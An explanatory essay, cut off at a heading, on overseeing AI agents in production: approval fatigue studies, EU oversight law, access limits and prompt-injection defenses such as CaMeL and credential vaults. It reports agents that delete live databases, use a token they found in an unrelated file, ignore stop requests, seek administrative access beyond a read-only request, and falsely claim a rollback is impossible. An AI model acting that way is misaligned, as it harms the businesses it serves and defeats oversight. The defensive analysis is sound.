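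*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that a model that cheats on a low-stakes task, such as a storage cleanup, is also a risk where more is at stake. Such cheating is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but good behavior in everyday tasks doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version of the model on simulated cybersecurity exercises. It carried out forbidden attacks at a higher rate than two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

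The two results are consistent. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have improved the model between versions. AISI's exercises also involved attacking computer systems, which gives an agent more reason to test boundaries than a storage cleanup does. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Still, a newer and more capable model broke this kind of rule more often than its predecessors, whereas newer models broke fewer rules in the Princeton study's airline tasks.

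Capability therefore seems to help most with work that is short, familiar and easy to check. It helps less with consistency on open-ended tasks, and its effect on rule-breaking varies with the company, the model and the kind of rule. A better model gives the shop good reason to expect more correct diagnoses, but much less reason to let the agent delete orders.

The shop could gather its own evidence by replaying the checkout outage on a staging copy, with the pending orders in place, and counting deletions separately from failed repairs. An agent that deletes the orders in 3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 replays without deleting them. The shop would need about 3,000 clean replays to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

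## Whether people can catch mistakes by approving actions

Few companies will run 3,000 replays every time they change models. Having a person check the agent's work is easier. The shop's on-call engineer could approve the agent's plan, approve each action, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review everything afterwards. The engineer sees different information in each case, and can catch different mistakes.

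### What the engineer sees

Suppose the agent has to submit a plan before it changes anything. At 2:10 the engineer reads four lines on a phone: roll back the 1:40 release, clear the stuck orders, restart the checkout service, confirm that errors fall. Anyone who knows the business can object to clearing the orders before the agent does any harm. But the agent may depart from the plan after it reads the next log file. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Several judged finished work largely by the agent's plan, as if the agent had followed it. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so some of these habits may be specific to that company.

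If the engineer approves each action, they see every tool call before it runs. They can catch a mistake visible in the call itself, such as a delete command on the orders table. They are less likely to catch one that depends on earlier steps. If the agent has already written the deletion into a script, the request may contain only the script's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Poor user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the request.

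An engineer watching the agent work sees a stream of log reads and commands. They might notice that the agent has moved from the release to the orders table, and stop it there. The deletion itself may take less than a second, so they have to recognize the preparations for it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched in real time and relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

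An attempt to interrupt can also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents, and in 42 of them somebody tried to stop the agent or take over and could not. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on after the user objected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. The shop's stop button therefore has to halt the harness or revoke the agent's credential, because a message asking the agent to stop is only more input to the model and may not stop it.

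When the engineer reviews the session at nine in the morning, they have the whole log, the current state of the database and time to compare the two. They could find both the deletion and the wrong diagnosis behind it. But by then they can only repair the damage and change the agent's setup before the next night.

### From Bainbridge to approval fatigue

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over. After a year with the shop's agent, an engineer who used to diagnose an outage every week might see only the hardest ones, which the agent couldn't solve, and would be out of practice.

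Later researchers described the related problems of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely because it usually works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of security prompts with similar findings. In a 2012 study, few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. In a 2010 study, people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked familiar.

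Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to agents. An agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose the skills needed to judge the requests. Mitchell and colleagues add a newer worry, that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the next model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

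The paper argues this without reporting an experiment of its own. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about how an engineer reads a rollback request. Others found that chatbot users mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are closer to the subject, but Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not fully independent support. The claim that supervising agents wears down the supervisor is plausible but untested, since Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that followed people supervising agents for months to see whether they caught fewer errors.

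They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize while a long plan is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task.

### How habits change with experience

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Among those who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee said that checking every request "really is exhausting".

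The carelessness is selective, however. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. If they do, a request to delete orders should get more attention than the twentieth request to read a log.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review their agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands or changing production settings. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem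 with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long developers had used agents. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect, so the results depend heavily on their screening.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* is useful because it records what people did. It found that experienced Claude Code users skip approvals more often than new users but also interrupt more. These experienced users had reached about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic takes the gradual growth as a sign that trust builds over time. It also notes that Claude Code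 asked for approval by default, so some users may simply have been changing a setting to suit them.

There are other reasons to be cautious about interpreting the interruptions. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay. Someone who approves every action can also refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as people turned approvals off even if they caught no more mistakes than before. The 97% of prompts that users accept, by Anthropic's count, is just as ambiguous, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

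### How many bad actions people stop

Yan measured how many planted mistakes people catch, analyzing results from 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

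Twelve of the 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. Thirty let it call the airport to confirm the flight, but many travelers would welcome that call, so part of the result reflects personal preference. Participants blocked about 68% of the other actions. They may have been careless because nothing real was at stake, but the session took only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue.

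Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. Their main example is an agent that may send an auditor summary totals only. A note in one of the documents, planted by an attacker, leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four displays:

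| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

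With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the bad requests. Most of the improvement came from showing them the facts in any form. The further improvement from replacing the log with a statement of consequences may be due to chance, because only 20 people used each display. The replacement made no difference for violations that ran through several intermediate steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display.

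Half the requests in this experiment were bad, which should have kept people alert. If only one request in a hundred were bad and reviewers behaved exactly as they did with the best display, they would refuse about 14 harmless requests and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the bad one. An engineer who keeps refusing harmless requests will probably start approving more of everything, making them less likely to stop the bad one.

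Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested review after the fact. Thirty-six programmers worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers caught and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily spotted defects that made the checks fail.

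An engineer who glanced at the shop's error graph in the morning would also mistake the drop after a deletion for a passed check. The programmers who found the hidden defects spent almost twice as long on the task as those who did not (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

Their results also bear on Bainbridge's argument. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If people catch errors through their skill at the underlying work, losing that skill matters a great deal. The results also give some support to the view that people adapt. Participants caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. However, seeing a failure may help only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task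 with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Across the three experiments, people stopped between 39% and 76% of the planted mistakes, depending mainly on the task and on what they could see. None of the participants was an on-call engineer dealing with a live outage. Such an engineer knows the system far better than a volunteer, but is also tired and under pressure because the business is losing sales every minute. For the agent that does damage about once every 20 nights, an approver who stopped 60% of the harmful actions would reduce that to roughly once every 50 nights, and would have to answer 50 requests a night.

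### Fewer requests, with more in them

Defenders of approval can reply that engineers should be asked to approve only steps that the shop can't undo, and that each request should be informative. If the shop's agent took irreversible steps as rarely as the agents in Anthropic's data on API customers (0.8% of tool calls), the engineer would get one request every two or three nights instead of 50 a night.

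The evidence that informative requests help is fairly good, though it comes mostly from one small experiment. The evidence that rarer requests help is weaker. In a second version of Yan's simulation, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to answer all 18 requests. Seeing fewer requests evidently doesn't make people better at judging them, but the session was too short to show whether it prevents fatigue over months.

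In a third version, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the actions came up. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who approved everything case by case. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

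A useful approval request for deleting the pending orders would quote the engineer's own instructions, give the number of orders and how many customers have paid, and state whether a backup exists. Software should collect these facts from the shop's systems, because the agent's own account may contain the mistake the engineer is supposed to catch. Hossain and colleagues build their display this way, from a record of what the agent did. They also tie the approval to the exact action, so it no longer counts if the agent changes the command after the engineer has read it.

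However, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which Hossain and colleagues cite, a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some remedies that don't depend on the display. The engineer could write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's, to avoid being anchored by it. The company could also plant a bad request now and then to see whether anyone refuses it. It would then know how often its own staff catch bad requests, instead of relying on a figure from volunteers in a simulation, and the tests might keep staff alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the results to rate employees.

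### Letting an agent do more as its record grows

A company can change the level of approval it requires over time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose "justified delegation", under which an agent may do more only where the company has evidence that it can trace the agent's actions, limit its authority, detect failures and recover from them, and that people can still step in. They offer this as a rule of thumb and don't claim to have tested it.

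The shop might begin by letting the agent propose rollbacks, then let it carry them out with approval, and later without it. Each kind of action needs its own record, since a hundred good rollbacks are no evidence that the agent will handle deletions correctly. Fifty rollbacks without a mistake rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 6%. At one outage a week, collecting that many would take almost a year, and a new model may make much of the record obsolete.

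The record also has to consist of outcomes rather than approvals. If engineers approve 40% of bad requests, an agent can make serious mistakes and still have a long run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly advises designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. So before the shop drops the approval step for rollbacks, somebody has to check each rollback the next day to see whether the release was at fault, whether the old version could read the database, and whether any orders went missing.

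A record of reliability may not be enough to persuade people to hand over control. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output. The list doesn't include approving every action in advance, so a company could probably comply in other ways, such as monitoring the system and having a working stop button.

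These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Cooley identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices or machinery.

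The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of AI in the stand-alone category. The category probably includes an agent that screens job applicants for an online shop, and perhaps one that helps run a power grid, but probably not one that restarts the shop's checkout service.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but do little to address whether they realistically can. Staying alert to automation bias is one such requirement. The programmers who missed hidden defects were mostly sure of their work, so a company won't learn much by asking reviewers whether they feel alert. It would learn more by planting some unsuitable candidates among the agent's recommendations and counting how many its recruiters reject.

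## Whether limits on access hold where instructions fail

Unlike approval, a limit on access does not depend on a person noticing a problem. But somebody has to set the limit correctly for every route the agent could take. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents with more access than their tasks required deleted live data or live systems. The companies involved disagree about whether the model or the permissions failed.

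### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-company community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Replit is a platform for creating software by describing it in plain language. The app had a live database of business contacts, and Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing.

According to SaaStr, the agent then got empty results from some database queries. Without asking, it ran destructive commands against the live database and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune reported at the time.

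SaaStr says the agent "lied", but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It may simply have given a plausible answer without the relevant information. Its later statement that it had panicked may also be unreliable, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation in its context window, and the explanation may not match what led to the commands.

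SaaStr says the agent ignored instructions that included eleven warnings in capital letters. In The Register's report, Lemkin mentions the warnings right after describing another problem, a database of 4,000 invented people, so it isn't clear which order they concerned. Lemkin found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit. The app also used a single database for testing and for live data, and SaaStr accepts some blame for never imagining that it did.

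Replit built the agent and ran the platform. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect the live database in one way, because its changes to the structure of the test database also apply to the live one when the owner publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm the rename, Replit deletes the data in that column.

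### PocketOS: nine seconds with a token meant for something else

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

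The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed its backups. The latest other backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

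More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to the old backup, and Crane published the post. But on Monday, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

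### Did the model fail, or the permissions?

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule that prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, because git is a program that tracks versions of code and the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. One would expect a capable model to see that the rule's purpose applied anyway, but the agent saw this only afterwards.

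Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that didn't work, but considers Railway's failures worse because they affect every customer: deletion requests that need no confirmation, tokens with far too much power, and backups stored in the same place as the data. Crane also concludes that system prompts in general are "advisory, not enforcing", so enforcement has to come from the systems an agent acts on.

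Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API treated it like a request from any other program. The token covered Crane's whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's Sarah Bedell put more of the blame on the customer's agent. She described it to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, as a "rogue customer AI" to which someone had granted a token with full permissions. However, nobody had granted the agent that token, which it found in a file.

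Crane writes that Railway's customers can't restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists determine where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have to work in production, so it might also have been able to delete the production volume. Only Railway's arrangement for outside apps, in which a user consents to particular permissions, seems to address Crane's complaint about operations.

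Railway's chief executive first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions in the dashboard. Railway has since extended that period to the API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

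PocketOS would have kept its database if either the model had asked first or the token had been unable to delete volumes. But a company can check a token much more easily than a model. It can test the token by trying once to delete an empty volume, and the result holds until somebody changes the token or the API. The company would need thousands of replays without a failure to be similarly confident about its agent.

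Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, seems to have reasoned the same way after a similar loss, which Chandler also describes. Grigorev had let a Claude Code agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent deleted the production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then added deletion protection and more backups, but did not change the agent's setup.

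Such incidents have continued with newer software. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Amazon's Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro resolve a problem, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people told the newspaper that this caused a 13-hour interruption to a system customers use to examine their cloud costs. Employees said Amazon treated such agents as an extension of the person using them and gave the agents the same permissions. They also said the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

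Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. AWS has since required peer review for production access.

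The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an outage. Amazon first said this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing service, then publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the problem stayed inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about later incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

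Amazon's defense is an argument for limiting what agents can access. If the permissions caused the outage, Kiro shouldn't have had them. Amazon compares Kiro with any other developer tool, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that command. An engineer with the same role might well have hesitated before deleting it. Companies often give engineers broad permissions because they trust them not to use most of them, but an agent with the same permissions won't necessarily be as cautious.

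### Whose permissions the agent uses

The simplest remedy for the Kiro problem is to give each agent its own account in every system it uses. The shop could then let its agent restart servers but not touch orders, regardless of the on-call engineer's own permissions. If something goes wrong, the database log shows the agent's account instead of the engineer's, and the shop can lock the agent out without locking out the person who has to repair the damage.

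A single powerful account is risky for an agent that serves many people. Suppose a support agent can read every customer's file, and a clerk who is allowed to see only one region asks it about a customer in another. The agent can look up the answer even though the clerk couldn't. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is delegated access, in which the agent acts with the permissions of whoever made the request, ideally reduced further to what the agent needs.

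Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how Managed Agents supports this. A vault stores one end user's credentials. When a customer's program starts a session for Alice, it names her vault, and the agent uses her Slack account. But anyone with an API key for the same workspace can also name Alice's vault. The shop should keep testing and production in separate workspaces, or a test program could start a session with live credentials. An alert, not a user, starts the shop's 2 a.m. agent, so that agent needs its own identity.

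Tokens can also be narrow in scope and short-lived, but the one at PocketOS was neither. If it had expired after fifteen minutes, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. A short lifetime doesn't help much while a token is still valid, though, because the agent needed only nine seconds.

PocketOS also had a staging environment, and its agent was working there. The separation didn't help because the agent could reach a credential that worked in production. Network limits can add another barrier. If an agent's sandbox can connect only to a short list of hosts, the agent can't use a stray token for any other host from inside it.

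Judging by the published accounts, these limits would have worked out quite differently in the three incidents:

| Limit | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity, with few permissions | Would have helped if the identity couldn't write to live data | Would probably have prevented the deletion | Wouldn't have helped, because the agent used a token it found |
| The credential can't delete | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the deletion |
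| The credential expires quickly | No help | No help | Probably enough, since the token was an old one |
| Testing and production use separate data and credentials | Would have prevented the deletion | Unclear | Enough only if no production token was in reach |
| The network blocks hosts the task doesn't need | No help | Probably no help | Enough if the task didn't need Railway's API |

### One rule for the 2 a.m. agent

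Permissions of this kind say yes or no to a whole type of action. The shop may want to allow a rollback in some circumstances and refuse it in others. It can put that condition in a small program between the harness and the release system, which checks every request before passing it on. The model can't change the program or talk it into an exception. A rule for the shop's agent might read:

```
Let the incident agent roll back the checkout service only if
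  1. the target is the release directly before the current one,
  2. the current release went live less than two hours ago,
  3. the current release did not change the database structure, and
  4. nobody has rolled back this service in the past hour.
Refuse any other change to production, and phone the engineer.
```

When the agent requests a rollback at 2:10, the program looks up the 1:40 release in the release system instead of relying on the agent's description, which might be wrong. If all four conditions hold, the rollback goes ahead without waking the engineer. The third condition covers cases where the older software can't read the current database. The fourth stops two subagents from each rolling back, which would go one version too far. If a planted line in the log tells the agent to install an old version with a known security hole, the first condition blocks the installation. A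 request to delete the pending orders falls under the last line, however convincing the agent's reasons are. So does a restart, unless the shop writes a rule for restarts.

The program can't determine whether the rollback is a good idea. The 1:40 release might be an urgent security fix that has nothing to do with the errors, and the rule would still let the agent remove it. The shop could add a condition that exempts security fixes, and then others as people think of more cases. Each condition makes the rule safer in a foreseen case, but it also makes the whole rule harder to test.

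The rule also applies only to the route where it is enforced. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions, but PocketOS's agent bypassed the delay by calling the API. If the shop's agent can open a command line on a server that holds a release token, it can roll back the software without sending the program a request. The release system should therefore accept rollbacks only from that program. A fixed set of tools limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still take a permitted action at the wrong time. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that Railway's own MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers a fixed set of tools.

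### Keeping the token out of the sandbox

Even a well-chosen token is dangerous if an attacker can copy it. As described above, Managed Agents therefore keeps access tokens out of the sandbox by connecting the code repository during setup and sending MCP calls through a proxy. The vault behind the proxy ties each credential to a single server address. The agent's call carries a token that identifies only the session, and the proxy uses it to find the right credential. According to Anthropic, the harness doesn't receive the credentials either.

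Many ordinary programs don't use MCP and instead read their secret from an environment variable, a named value that any program in the sandbox can read. For these programs, Anthropic now puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox and swaps in the real secret as a request leaves. OpenAI does the same in the sandboxes it hosts. An agent that prints the variable sees only the placeholder. However, the placeholder doesn't work for calculations inside the sandbox that need the real secret, such as signing a document with a secret key.

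Where the swap can happen also matters. OpenAI requires the customer to list the exact hosts that may receive a secret. Anthropic offers an unrestricted setting, which leaves the sandbox's network policy as the only boundary, according to its documentation. If the shop chose that setting and also let the sandbox reach any website, an attacker could use text the agent reads to tell it to send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the service would replace the placeholder with the real secret on the way out.

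With the hosts restricted, these methods make it very hard to steal a token and use it from another computer. But the agent can still use the access, and so can anyone who manages to steer the agent. Text planted in a log might lead the agent to send malicious code to the repository, and the connection would allow it. At PocketOS, a vault would have helped because the agent would have found no usable token in a file. But if PocketOS had connected Railway as a tool with permission to delete volumes, the agent could have deleted the database through the proxy just as fast.

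A short list of permitted tools can limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent connects to GitHub but may call only two tools, one that searches reported bugs and one that reads them. Even a fully hijacked agent couldn't change code through that connection.

Vaults also differ in how deleting a credential affects a running agent. Anthropic rechecks stored credentials periodically, so a deletion reaches sessions already under way, though the documentation doesn't specify the interval. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential neither revokes the token nor stops a running session, so the agent might keep working with full access. To cut it off, the engineer has to cancel the session and revoke the token with the company that issued it.

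### Defenses against planted instructions

Model makers train their models to ignore instructions planted in data, but nobody can guarantee that they always will. Some defenses are therefore designed on the assumption that an attack will sometimes succeed, and they limit which capabilities the agent can combine.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the simplest of these, recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent whose job needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

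To steal customer records through an agent, an attacker must be able to get text to the agent, and the agent must be able to read the records and send them somewhere. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft.

The shop's agent has all three properties, because it reads logs that contain text from outsiders, can see orders and can change production. The shop could split the job between two agents. The first would have no power to act, and would read the logs and fill in a form with three fields: the affected service, the time the errors began and the suspected release. The second would see only the form and could request a rollback. An attacker could still get the first agent to name the wrong release, but couldn't pass the second a command in free text.

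An agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. One that reads untrusted text and can restart servers might restart them repeatedly on an attacker's orders without ever seeing private data. The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, like the one at PocketOS. The agent there had sensitive access and could change things but apparently received no hostile input, so Meta's rule would have allowed it to run.

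*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out code line by line. Suppose someone on the shop's staff asks CaMeL to send a customer the invoice that the customer requested by email.

1. The first model sees only the staff member's request. It writes a short program: find the customer's latest email, extract the invoice number, fetch that invoice, and send it to the address on file.
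2. The second model reads the email and returns the invoice number. It can't call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the shop's rules, for example that an invoice may go only to the customer it belongs to.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send every invoice to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The attacker may be able to change the invoice number, but can't add a step to the program. Unlike training a model to resist attacks, this protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

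CaMeL's defense somewhat reduces the useful work an agent can do. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL solved 77% with its security guarantees in place, while a system without the defense solved 84%. Companies would also have to write and maintain the rules, and a rule that often sends doubtful cases to a person brings back approval fatigue.

For some businesses, losing seven percentage points would be acceptable. The shop's outage agent would probably lose more, because CaMeL's first model has to write the program before the system reads any untrusted data. An investigation can rarely be planned that far ahead, since the contents of the first log determine which one to open next. The program can include branches for causes an engineer foresaw, but the more it relies on them, the closer the system comes to an ordinary workflow. CaMeL would therefore suit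 the shop's refunds and invoices better than its outages.

### Where the limits themselves give way

The access that makes many agents useful also makes them risky. Kernel, which provides web browsers for software agents, has an agent that connects directly to its databases of usage and customer conversations, according to a customer statement published by Anthropic. The agent reads 30 days of usage data in seconds and flags sudden surges, which Kernel's staff then check with the customer. Without access to the conversations, the agent would presumably be safer but less able to tell an intended surge from a fault. The arrangement may still be a reasonable compromise because staff contact the customer.

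Restrictions can also lead staff to give an agent too much access. If the shop's agent keeps failing because it lacks access, a busy engineer may give it an administrator's token as an overnight fix and forget to revoke it. A slightly broader permission that the shop has considered is safer than a narrow one that staff regularly bypass.

An agent may look for a way around a limit without help from staff. PocketOS's agent searched for a token it needed, and in one of Anthropic's own sessions Claude Code sought full administrative control after a request for read-only access to billing. More capable models will probably be better at finding ways around limits. A limit will stop them only if no other route exists, and a company that has added tools and accounts for years may not know every route that exists.

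Misconfiguration is the most common weakness in these incidents. Amazon blamed a role with too many permissions, and Railway blamed a token with the wrong scope. The companies that build the models make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

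An engineer can look for such errors by using the agent's identity inside its sandbox and trying to delete a dummy order through every tool, from the command line, and with any token found in the files. At PocketOS, searching the files the agent could reach would have uncovered the domain token, and testing that token on an empty volume would have shown what it could delete.

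## Whether software can spot a bad action in time

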